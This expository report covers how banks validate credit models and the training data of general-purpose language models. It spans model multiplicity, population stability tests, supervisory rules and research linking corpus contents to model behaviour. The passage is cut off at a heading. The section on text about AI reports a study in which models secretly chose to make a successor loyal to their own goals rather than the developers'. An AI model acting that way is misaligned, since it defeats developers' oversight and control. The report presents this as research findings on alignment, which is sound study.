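These are worst cases, which the researchers found by searching for the models that disagreed most. When they instead fitted 1,100 models with different settings, as a developer might, ambiguity fell to 10% and discrepancy to 7%. Marx and colleagues also proved that discrepancy can't exceed twice the best model's error rate plus the permitted difference in accuracy, because two yes-or-no predictions conflict only where one of them is wrong. The best COMPAS model was wrong about a third of the time, so the limit there was high, at roughly two-thirds. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found that having many similarly accurate models did not necessarily produce severe disagreement in their prison data, and that agreement was often much higher than the theoretical minimum.

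The size of the problem varies greatly between datasets, so a lender would have to measure it on its own data. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* covers only yes-or-no predictions, but *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures to risk scores by counting people whose estimated risk would change by at least a chosen amount. A lender might count applicants whose estimated probability of default changes by two percentage points or more. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends similar measures to providers of AI systems under the European Union's AI Act.

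US credit law requires lenders to justify refusals, and *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) repeats the argument that this is harder when an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for the same difficulty. The effect on lending is less clear when a loan officer makes the final decision. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), research on multiplicity generally doesn't check whether disagreement between models changes what people decide. The paper sets out to test this in college admissions by randomly assigning which of two equally accurate models' scores a reviewer sees.

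A developer can remove much of the variation by training many models and taking a majority vote. Black and colleagues combined 20 networks this way and withheld the answer when the vote was too close. No two such groups then gave conflicting answers on any test case. The groups gave no answer for 2.3% of the Taiwanese cases and 16.5% of the German ones, which a lender could pass to a person. This is practical for a credit model that trains in minutes, but a developer is unlikely to pretrain a large language model 20 times for the same purpose.

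### The assumption that data review can test

Even so, there is a good case for data review. The lender's decision trees learned how to treat a fourth missed payment from borrowers in the sample. For flexible models, then, the data determine most of what the assumptions used to determine, and a validator who wants to know why the model behaves as it does has to examine the data. Bank practice already reflects this. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) begins its account of conceptual soundness with the completeness, accuracy, consistency and relevance of the data, and only then turns to the model's inputs.

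Learned models also still rely on one real assumption, that future cases will resemble the sample. D'Amour and colleagues describe a test on held-out data as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from the same source. Say the tree model misclassifies 8% of 4,000 held-out loans. If next year's applicants come from the same population, its error rate on them should be within about 0.8 percentage points of that. This holds whatever the seed, and even if the validator doesn't know what the trees learned, because the lender tested the finished model.

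This assumption does all four jobs. It must hold for the 8% to be right. The validator can test it without running the model, by comparing new applicants with old ones. It limits the model's use to people like those in the sample, which excludes small businesses. She can also work out at least part of what happens if it fails. Suppose the model misclassifies 5% of applicants with no missed payments, who made up 80% of the sample, and 20% of the rest. If the second group grows from 20% to 30% of applicants, the expected error rate rises from 8% to 9.5%, as long as the error rate within each group stays the same.

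This has two limits. The 8% came from running the model, so the data review supplements a test of results rather than replacing it. The contract also covers only averages, and an error rate can be steady while the predictions for particular people depend on the seed, as they did for the Taiwanese customers.

A lender can also put some assumptions back into a learned model by restricting what *A* can produce. Singh and Castillo built models in which an inmate's progress in rehabilitation always lowers the risk score, and these models predicted better. A lender could likewise require that another missed payment never improves an applicant's score. A validator can challenge that rule like any other stated assumption, and it holds for every seed and every dataset.

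The claim about resemblance is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because someone at the bank must first define the future cases, such as next year's loan applications, and then choose which of the model's training datasets to compare them with.

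## How do banks test whether a sample is representative, and does the test work for general-purpose models?

Banks routinely check whether new cases resemble a credit model's sample. The main advantage of this check is speed, because the lender can compare this month's applicants with the borrowers of 2021–2023 immediately, but may have to wait a year to find out which of this month's borrowers default.

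### Setting up the comparison

The validator first defines the target population, the people on whom the lender will use the model. For the scorecard, this is everyone who will apply for a personal loan next year, including those the lender will turn down. Since none of these applications exist yet, she uses recent applicants instead, such as the last 1,000.

She then compares the two groups on each input: debt, missed payments and years in the job. If some recent loans are old enough, she compares default rates too. She also needs to know some of the lender's history:

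- If unemployment was unusually low in the sample years, people with heavy debts may have coped better than they would now.
- If the lender has since capped debt at 45% of income, the sample includes people it would no longer accept.
- If staff recorded a default after four missed payments until 2022 and after three since then, the early records make default look too rare.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for EU banks, asks for much the same checks in its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017). The guidelines apply to the default and loss models that banks use to calculate their own capital requirements. Banks should compare the sample with their current loans in terms of the model's scope, the definition of default, the spread of risk characteristics, and lending and recovery policies. They should also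 specify their statistical tests in a written policy, which makes it harder to pick a test after seeing which one the sample passes.

### The population stability index

The usual measure for comparing one input is the population stability index, or PSI. The validator divides the input into bands and works out

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) · ln(*a* / *e*)

where *e* is a band's share of the development sample, *a* is its share of the current group, and Σ means adding up the results for all the bands. Suppose she does this for debt.

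| Debt as a share of income | Sample, *e* | New applicants, *a* | (*a* − *e*) · ln(*a* / *e*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.035 |
| 10–20% | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| 20–35% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 35–50% | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Over 50% | 10% | 15% | 0.020 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.080 |

*a* − *e* and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no entry can be negative and a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another. The logarithm also gives more weight to large proportional changes. The lowest and highest bands both moved by five percentage points, but the lowest adds more to the total because its share halved.

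In a study of the index's statistical properties, Yurdakul and Naranjo give the rule of thumb that banks use. A PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher means the bank should act. By that standard, the lender has no cause for concern.

The PSI thresholds have little theory behind them. Edward Lewis, who named the index in a 1994 book on credit scoring, popularised them without presenting the index as a statistical test. They therefore do not adjust for how many people the bank is comparing. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly (*B* − 1)(1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *B* is the number of bands and *n* and *m* are the sizes of the two groups. For 20,000 old loans, 1,000 new applicants and five bands, this average is about 0.004, so a PSI of 0.08 is almost certainly a real shift. With only 100 new applicants and ten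 bands, it is about 0.09, and the index would exceed the warning threshold roughly a third of the time even if nothing had changed.

A shift below the threshold can also be expensive. Suppose the default rates in the five bands are 2%, 3%, 5%, 8% and 14%. The overall rate is then 5.8% for the sample and 6.65% for the new applicants, or about 15% more defaults. The scorecard would account for this because debt is one of its inputs. But a lender that had set money aside for a 5.8% rate would not have enough.

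### Changes that the index misses

Tom (2022), in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*, notes that the PSI ignores the order of the bands. If the new applicants had moved towards less debt by the same amounts, with shares of 15%, 25%, 40%, 15% and 5%, the PSI would still be 0.08, even though the expected default rate would have fallen to just under 5%. Tom adds that the PSI also depends on how the analyst sets the bands. Merging the two lowest bands in the table into one, and the two highest into another, reduces the PSI to 0.07.

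The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test avoids both problems. For every level of debt, the validator works out what share of each group falls below it, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. In the table, 30% of the sample had debts under 20% of income, compared with 20% of new applicants, so the largest gap is at least ten percentage points. With groups of this size, chance would produce a gap above 4.4 points only about 5% of the time, so the test flags a change that the PSI rule passes. But with 20,000 people in each group, it would flag a gap of only 1.4 points, which may be too small to matter, so a validator also has to consider the size of the difference.

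Both methods examine one input at a time. Suppose 20% of borrowers in the sample had heavy debts, 20% had missed payments, and 4% had both. Among new applicants, the first two figures are still 20%, but 16% have both. The PSI is zero for each input, even though the share with both problems has quadrupled.

To catch this, the validator can train a second model to tell the two groups apart. She mixes equal numbers of old and new records, labels each one "old" or "new", trains a classifier on part of the mixture, and tests it on the rest. If the groups are alike, the classifier will be right about half the time, and its accuracy on 2,000 test records will rarely exceed about 52%. In this example, the best possible classifier would be right 62% of the time. She can also look at the records that the classifier most confidently labelled "new", which will mostly belong to people with both problems.

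None of these methods would show that people with the same debts and payment history had begun to default more often. Sudjianto and Zhang call this concept drift, to distinguish it from data drift, a change in the inputs. To detect concept drift, they match each new loan with the most similar old ones and compare the model's errors on the two sets. If the errors differ, the relationship between the inputs and default has probably changed. This method needs repayment results, so it is slower than the others.

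### The applicants the lender turned down

A comparison of inputs also can't test the scorecard's assumption about rejected applicants.

Suppose 1,000 people with three missed payments applied in 2021–2023. Loan officers accepted 200 of them, mostly because these people had savings, which nobody recorded. Of the 200, 10% defaulted. If 30% of the other 800 would have defaulted, the true rate for the whole group is 26%, but the lender observed only the 10%. The scorecard would work well enough while the officers kept turning away the same kind of applicant. If the lender then let the scorecard approve loans by itself, it would be lending to the whole group based on the default rate of the 200 people the officers had chosen.

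Lenders can estimate the missing results in several ways, a practice called reject inference. One is to count each of the 200 borrowers five times, to stand for all 1,000 applicants. This would make the sample's inputs match the applicants' and improve the PSI, but the default rate would stay at 10%. The method works only if the officers based their decisions entirely on the recorded facts. The lender could also ask a credit bureau whether rejected applicants repaid loans from other companies, but some will have found no other lender, and others may have borrowed on different terms.

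The most convincing evidence comes from lending to a random sample of the applicants a lender would normally refuse. If the lender approved 400 of them, it could estimate the group's default rate to within about 4.5 percentage points. At a rate of 30%, about 120 of those loans would default.

How much rejected applicants matter depends on what the model is for. According to an EBA discussion paper (2026), EU law requires the data behind a capital model to represent the bank's actual borrowers or loans. Rejected applicants aren't among them, so the same 20,000 loans could be representative for calculating capital but not for deciding whom to accept. A datasheet entry of just "representative" is therefore of little use to the validator.

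### What supervisors ask for

Article 174(c) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires representative data, and the EBA guidelines explain how to meet this requirement. A bank that finds an important difference between the sample and its own customers should deal with it, for example by using another sample or by adding the characteristic that differs to the model as an input. If the bank uses outside data, it should get enough information from the supplier to judge whether the data represent its own customers and processes.

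The EBA may soon relax part of this. Under a recent consultation on models of how much customers will draw from their credit lines, banks would have more flexibility with the data they use to build a model. For the data they use to test it, representativeness "remains essential" because unrepresentative data may bias the results. In the February 2026 discussion paper, the EBA considers applying the same approach to models of default and loss.

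The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has a separate part on machine learning in its guide to internal models. The ECB (2026) loosely defines machine learning as complex techniques with many parameters and limited explainability, which would cover the lender's decision trees but not its logistic regression. Under the guide, banks should check the input data for missing values and possible sources of bias. The ECB also considers it best practice to set standards for judging whether the types, amounts and sources of data suit the technique, including when the data are text. When people decide the labels, banks should give them clear guidelines and regularly check for systematic differences between labellers.

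The ECB also expects validators to test models on data from a later period than the training data, and to assess how much chance in training affects the results. If training uses random numbers, the bank should store the seeds and, in some cases, the order of the training records. These expectations address the problem of models that differ only by seed, which comparing samples would not reveal.

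In the United Kingdom, *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), a supervisory statement from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), covers all kinds of bank models. It says that development data should be representative of the portfolios, products or customers the bank intends to use the model for. If they aren't, the bank should assess the likely effect, reflect the extra uncertainty in the model's risk rating, and tell users about the limitation. It should document any substitute data and have them independently validated. For capital models, the PRA's *Data representativeness* (2024) closely follows the EBA's list of things to compare. The PRA (2026) included the statement containing that text in its final policy in January, for implementation in 2027.

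These texts mostly say what banks "should" do, but *Qualitative Validation*, from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, states that an independent validation must cover the sources, filters and time period of a statistical model's data, and any sampling methods.

### Why the comparison breaks down for a general-purpose model

Suppose a bank wants to use a general-purpose model to draft credit memos. Even if the developer gives the bank's validator complete access to the training data, the validator can't carry out most of the comparison needed to test whether the data is representative.

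To test whether a sample is representative, a reviewer has to start with a target population. The developer of a general-purpose model didn't have one. If the bank supplies its own, the reviewer knows before testing that the training corpus will fail, because nobody drew it as a sample of loan applications. If the bank also uses the model to answer complaints and write code, the reviewer would have three target populations for the same corpus.

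The validator then needs a list of inputs. The scorecard has three. The PRA asks banks to record a model's operating boundaries, which are essentially the range of the data used to fit it. A loan application in free text has no fixed set of measurements. The validator could invent some, such as length, language or topic, but the result would depend on which ones she chose.

Suppose a bank compares documents by topic, and banking documents make up 0.5% of the training corpus and 99% of what the bank will give the model. With two bands, "banking" and "everything else", the PSI is about 9.7, almost 40 times the level at which banks are supposed to act. Yet in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.5% is 50 billion tokens, equivalent to several hundred thousand books about banking. The model may have learned far more about loans from that 0.5% than it could have from the bank's entire archive. A classifier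 could probably tell loan applications from web pages almost perfectly, but that wouldn't show whether the model writes bad memos.

Developers also distort the mixture on purpose. They often repeat sources they consider valuable, such as encyclopaedias or computer code, and remove pages they consider poor. Credit modellers do something similar when defaults are rare. The EBA guidelines allow a sample to have a different proportion of defaults from the bank's loans, provided that it has enough of both outcomes and the bank documents the difference. But a credit modeller can undo the distortion. If 2% of borrowers default and she builds a logistic regression on a sample that is half defaults, she subtracts ln(49), or about 3.9, from the formula's constant to bring the probabilities back to the right level. Nobody has an equivalent correction for a language model trained three times on an encyclopaedia,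 and its developer wouldn't want one, because the repetition was meant to improve the model.

Even without these adjustments, the web would not be a sample of any bank's customers, because the people who write most about credit are not typical of those who use it. A customer who always pays on time may never write about it, while one angry borrower can post many times and a company that sells loans can publish thousands of pages. What they write also seldom records whether anyone repaid a loan, so the validator has no default rate to compare and no definition of default to check. The pages that the developer removed are a little like rejected applicants, since the final corpus contains no trace of them.

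The check on time period is the only original check that works reasonably well for general-purpose models, because the date of the newest text shows which lending rules are too recent to be in the corpus.

A developer might reply that such a large corpus doesn't need to be representative, because it contains something relevant to almost any task. This has merit, because a flexible model needs enough examples of the cases it will face, and their share of the total matters much less. The EBA guidelines for credit models already include a similar standard, that the sample should adequately reflect the range of values among the bank's customers. But it's hard to know how many examples are enough, and which documents count as examples. For the decision trees, a validator can count the borrowers with four missed payments and see that thirty is too few. She can't yet do the same for the examples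 that teach a general-purpose model to notice that a company's cash flow doesn't support its loan. The reply is weakest for anything specific to one bank, such as its internal abbreviations, which may not appear in the corpus at all.

The April 2026 guidance in the United States excludes generative AI, but the PRA's definition of a model includes qualitative output and so seems to cover a system that drafts memos. A British bank that takes the principle on data literally would have to record that the model's training data does not represent the bank's customers. It could still use the model if it assessed the effect, gave the model a higher risk rating and warned the people who use it.

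### Comparing the test set with the bank's own queries

The comparison does work on the smaller datasets that a bank chooses itself. Before relying on the model, the bank would normally collect some past applications, have the model draft memos, and ask credit officers to mark the errors. These applications form an evaluation set, and its target population is the applications that staff will give the model. The EBA wants to keep the full requirement for this kind of data.

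Suppose an evaluation set is 70% loan renewals, 20% new business loans and 10% property loans, and the model makes a serious error in 2%, 6% and 15% of them respectively. Its overall error rate is 4.1%. After a month's trial, the bank finds that the actual shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. The PSI is 0.18, in the "moderate" range. If the error rate for each type of loan stays the same, the expected error rate on the bank's real work is 5.8%.

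To find differences she didn't think to measure, she can train a classifier to distinguish the logged queries from the evaluation set, then read the queries it identifies most confidently. She might discover that staff paste in whole email chains or ask about applications in Polish, and that the evaluation set contains neither. A bank can apply the same methods to a fine-tuning set, although a deliberately unbalanced set may be better for teaching the model about rare cases.

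The log can have a selection problem like the one with rejected applicants. If staff learn that the model is bad at property loans, they will stop using it for those loans, which will then disappear from the log. A new evaluation set based on the log would make the model look better than it is. The bank could avoid this by drawing cases from its loan files instead, or by asking staff to run a random selection of applications through the model.

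As with the tree model's held-out loans, all of this supports a test of results and doesn't replace the missing assumptions.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires representative data. Article 10 covers high-risk systems, which include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness but not those that detect fraud. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors "in view of the intended purpose". ("Validation" here means tuning a model during development, not the work of a bank validator.) Developers must also take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires.

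Article 10 also requires developers to write down their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent, which is unusual for a rule about data. For the scorecard, one such assumption would be that three missed payments in a year are a good stand-in for the lender's losses. A validator could challenge that assumption in the usual way, whether the model was a logistic regression or a set of decision trees.

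These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, including credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

Article 10 is straightforward to apply to the lender's decision trees because it refers to a system's intended purpose. A bank that turned a general-purpose model into a tool for assessing personal loan applicants would give it such a purpose, and would probably take on the developer's duties for the resulting system. The bank could show that its fine-tuning and testing data suited that purpose, but Article 10 doesn't specify what it would have to show about a pretraining corpus that another company assembled years earlier for no particular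 purpose.

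## How well do the contents of a corpus predict what a model learns?

Researchers have measured some simple relationships between corpora and behaviour, usually by training several models that differ only in their data and comparing the results. A validator could use some of these relationships to predict what a model will do, but datasheets often leave out the facts she would need about the corpus. Nobody can calculate an effect as complex as how a change of ten percentage points in the share of forum text would alter a credit memo.

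### Facts and copied passages

Factual recall is the simplest case. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compares models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, those are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the questions that had about ten such documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

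To test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues chose questions with varying numbers of relevant documents and trained a smaller model twice, once on a full corpus and once with all of those documents deleted. The deletion made the model much worse on facts that had appeared in many documents, but it made little difference on rare facts, because both versions usually failed on those.

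To apply this, a validator would have to search the corpus for the specific lending rule she is interested in, because a count of banking documents isn't enough. When the subject and the answer rarely appeared together, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them didn't predict accuracy. A corpus could therefore contain a million pages about mortgages and still not teach the model that rule. Model size matters too, since on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest. Today's models are much better than both, so the 2022 percentages won't apply to them, even if the general pattern does.

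If the developer won't share its corpus, a public one may be a reasonable substitute for predicting what the model learns. Kandpal and colleagues counted relevant documents in five corpora and found that facts common in one were nearly always common in the others, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

Models also copy passages word for word, and this too depends on repetition. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models copy more when they are larger, when a passage appears more often in the training data, and when the prompt is longer. All three relationships are roughly log-linear, so going from one copy of a passage to ten has about the same effect as going from ten to a hundred.

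In a later experiment, *Hubble* (2025) inserted sentences into the training data a known number of times, then checked whether the model preferred each one to a paraphrase it had not seen. Models began to prefer the inserted sentences after as few as four copies. In one controlled test, *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) predicted how much models had memorised in total with an average error of 1.7%.

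The entry on duplicates in the complaints datasheet therefore helps the validator judge the risk of a leak. If the same complaint appears in forty email threads, a model that the bank fine-tunes on them is more likely to repeat it word for word, including any personal details the team failed to remove. The validator can count the copies, but the link between duplication and repetition is an average over many passages, so she can't use it to predict whether a particular complaint will leak.

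### Average loss

A model's loss on a body of text is its average pretraining penalty per token, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. A data-mixture scaling law predicts the loss from the share of the corpus that comes from each source. One common version is

*L* = *c* + *b* · e^(−Σ *A*ⱼ*p*ⱼ)

where *L* is the loss on one kind of text, *p*ⱼ is the share of source *j*, and *A*ⱼ measures how much that source helps. The constant *c* is a floor that no mixture can get below, and *b* sets how much the mixture can matter. Researchers estimate *A*, *b* and *c* by training small models on different mixtures.

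Suppose that a corpus contains only forum posts and business documents, with shares *F* and *B*, and that small training runs give a loss on business text of

2 + 1.5 · e^(−(0.2*F* + 1.2*B*))

The loss is 2.66 with 38% forum posts and 2.60 with 28%. The model trained with 28% would typically give the right next token about 6% more probability, for example 32% instead of 30%. A validator couldn't calculate this from the share of forum posts in a datasheet alone. Even with this calculation, the validator has no way to convert the 0.06 difference in loss into a number of mistakes in a credit memo.

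*Aioli* (2024) tested the formula on training runs in six settings, where it explained about 99% of the variation in loss on average. Its typical error was around 0.03, which is half the difference in the example.

Applying the basic mixture law to a larger model is harder. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) points out that the law has no term for scale and needs one before it can extrapolate. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes one solution, which assumes that the mixture changes only the loss floor and that more data and more parameters reduce the loss at the same rate whatever the mixture. Another solution lets the mixture affect the rate as well, which could be more accurate but requires more training runs to estimate. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), a new formula chose better mixtures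 than four existing methods in all four settings tested, but the researchers who proposed the formula also ran the comparison. The field hasn't settled on one law.

*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) blames repetition for the failure of small mixture experiments to scale. Suppose a source has 1 billion tokens and makes up 10% of the mixture. A small run on 5 billion tokens uses half of the source once, while a run on 1 trillion tokens goes through all of it a hundred times. The model presumably learns much less from the hundredth reading than from the first, and the repetition makes copying more likely.

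### Choosing between two corpora

A developer often only needs to know which of two corpora will produce the better model. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well small training runs predict this. They trained models on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds. They ranked the corpora by the small models' scores on ten multiple-choice tests and compared that ranking with the one for the largest models.

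Magnusson and colleagues compared 25 corpora, which form 300 pairs. Predictions based on models with 150 million parameters picked the corpus that was better for full-size models in about 80% of the pairs, while guessing would be right in 50%. Training each small model took about 2% of the computing needed for a full-size one. They also tried eight methods that extrapolate from several model sizes, but none predicted better with the same amount of computing.

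The 80% is for the average of the ten tests, and some tests were much easier to predict than others. Tiny models were enough to rank corpora on easy science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, nothing worked much better than chance except partly trained versions of the largest models. Small models can't write working programs, so their scores on two programming tests were useless for ranking corpora, but the probability they gave to a correct program predicted the better corpus about 80% of the time. Using probabilities instead of scores didn't help with two mathematics tests. A validator would therefore need to find out whether small models can predict the quality of credit memos, and nobody has tested this.

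Magnusson and colleagues made their predictions by training models on the corpus and measuring the results, not by reading a description of it. The researchers who fitted the scaling laws did the same. A bank that wants this kind of evidence should ask the developer for the results of its small training runs.

### Removing a topic

Removing a subject from the corpus has a more predictable effect than changing its share. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the removal of biology text that could help someone build a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without that text.

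Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms, then either removed it or passed it to a classifier that checked whether it was about the dangerous topics. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Most of the flagged text was probably harmless, since the researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little.

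To measure what the models had lost, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder version, in which the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. The models trained on filtered data scored about the same as chance on this version, while their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no clear decline.

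The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, the filtered models resisted the fine-tuning more than ten times longer than models whose safeguards were added after pretraining.

But the filtered models could still use the information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. A validator who knows that a corpus lacks certain facts can therefore predict what the model will say from memory, but she also has to check which documents the bank's software adds to the prompt.

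In another experiment, the researchers added false text about the dangerous topics. They expected it to suppress the models' knowledge further, but it often raised the scores of models trained on filtered data. They suspect that the false text made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. A reviewer who knew that the added documents were false would probably not have predicted this.

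### Political attitudes

An attitude is harder to trace than a fact because no single document contains it. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compares the opinions in several training datasets with those of the models trained on them. It uses three model families, OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, whose corpora don't overlap.

Researchers had language models classify random samples of documents. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents were clearly left- or right-leaning, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was between 1.7 and 2.6 in the pretraining corpora and rose to 6.3 in one of the smaller datasets used for later training.

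For eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, they calculated a stance for each dataset,

(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

where *S* is the number of documents that support a policy and *O* is the number that oppose it. If 300 documents support more spending on welfare and 100 oppose it, the stance is 0.5. They measured the models' stances with 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. Because models often change their answers when the wording changes, each statement had six versions and twelve sets of instructions, and each model answered every combination 30 times.

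The correlation between a dataset's stances and its model's stances averaged 0.88. Pythia's was only 0.66, and with just eight issues and many invalid answers, that could be due to chance.

The average correlation is high, and a datasheet could easily include a corpus's stance. But the stances of the pretraining corpora also had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so Falcon2 would presumably have matched OLMo 3's corpus almost as well as its own. The result is good evidence that models share the general leanings of text on the web, but weaker evidence that a reviewer could use the differences between two corpora to predict how their models will differ. Ceron and colleagues stress that the correlation isn't causal, and that changing the data might not change the model's opinions in proportion.

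### Text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that reads many stories about AI systems behaving badly will behave badly itself. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. One corpus was ordinary web text. They removed most discussion of AI from another. To the remaining two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult decisions. The AI systems chose badly in one of these corpora and well in the other.

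The test consisted of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own goals. The researchers counted secret loyalty to the model's goals as misaligned. They had written thousands of synthetic documents for each scenario in the first group below and none for those in the second group.

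| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A reviewer who read the four corpora would have ranked the models correctly on the first group of scenarios. She would probably not have guessed that the good examples had six times the effect of the bad ones, or that the bad examples made no difference in the new scenarios.

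After all four models went through the same later training, which included fine-tuning on conversations and preference data, their ranking changed on the scenarios with matching documents. The model trained on documents about AI behaving well was still the best, but the one trained on extra examples of bad behaviour now made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

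Timing mattered as well. After the later training, the model that had trained on good examples throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 13% of the time. Another model, which had trained on only about a tenth as many, all at the very end of pretraining, made them 15% of the time. A datasheet that gives the amount of each kind of text but not when it was used in pretraining would make these two models look very different, though they behaved similarly.

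These results are still answers to two-option questions, and the models are too small to carry out the actions they chose. Tice and colleagues had the budget for only one run per corpus, so the smaller differences, such as 45% versus 51%, may be partly due to the random seed.

### A case where toxic text helped

Later training can reverse the apparent effect of a corpus. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic and scored the output with an automatic tool from 0 to 100, where higher is more toxic.

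| Correction | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preference data | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering means adjusting the model's internal values while it generates text, here away from the pattern associated with toxic text. Without any correction, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the model trained only on clean text, but it was less toxic than that model with any of the corrections in the table.

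Li and colleagues think that a model trained on very few toxic examples never forms a distinct internal representation of toxicity, so toxicity can't be suppressed cleanly. As evidence, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxic text somewhat more accurately from the internal values of a model trained on data that included 4chan. But with steering, toxicity rose again when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training text. Stronger steering lowered the toxicity score to 2.6 but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The models were small, and the best proportion of 4chan could be quite different for a large one.

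A reviewer with descriptions of the two corpora would almost certainly have preferred the clean one. That would have been the wrong choice for the model people would actually use, though it would have been right for a model that nobody planned to correct. However detailed the descriptions were, the reviewer would also have needed to know about the later training to see this.

### What this means for the credit memo

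O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering worked for dangerous biology, although other researchers had found that it sometimes backfires with toxic text. Precise facts come from a small number of documents, so a model can't learn them once those documents are gone. A tendency, such as rudeness or going along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from many sources. This explanation fits the 4chan result but fits the AI scenarios less well, because removing discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices, though by much less than adding good examples did.

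How well a bank's validator can predict what a model has learned depends on which part of the credit memo she is worried about. She can predict fairly well whether the model knows a lending rule if she can search the corpus for it, since Kandpal et al. and O'Brien et al. both changed the data and saw knowledge change with it. At least the developer can also predict how well the model predicts ordinary business prose, by fitting a scaling law to small training runs.

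The model may also have learned an attitude, such as suspicion of companies with heavy debts. She could reasonably guess the direction of this attitude by counting the documents that express it. The political study supports such a guess, but she can't use the study to predict how strong the attitude will be or how it will differ from another model's.

She may care most about whether the model points out the problem or writes a favourable memo anyway when a loan officer who clearly wants an approval gives it accounts that don't add up. The closest evidence comes from Tice and colleagues. In their new scenarios, good examples had a large effect and bad examples had none. Even in the scenarios with matching documents, later training changed how the models ranked. Given these results, reading the corpus wouldn't tell her what to expect, so she would have to test such cases on the finished model.

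## Can a model's behaviour be traced back to the data that caused it?

Suppose the validator gives the finished model some accounts that don't add up, and it drafts a favourable memo. She wants to know where this failure came from. Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output.

### Removing an example and training again

The ideal method is for the developer to remove one training example, retrain the model without it, and measure how much the output changes. For the memo, the developer could measure the probability that the model gives to the sentence "cash flow supports the loan". If removing a document lowers that probability from 60% to 45%, the document influenced the output.

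A complete answer would require training a new model for every example. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts about 3.2 billion documents in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, so the developer would need about 3.2 billion training runs.

Even with unlimited computing power, the experiment could be misleading. If 10,000 documents all teach the same habit, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each would score about zero even though together they are the whole cause. The random seed also affects the memo, so the developer has to fix the seed and the order of the data, or average over many runs.

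### Influence functions

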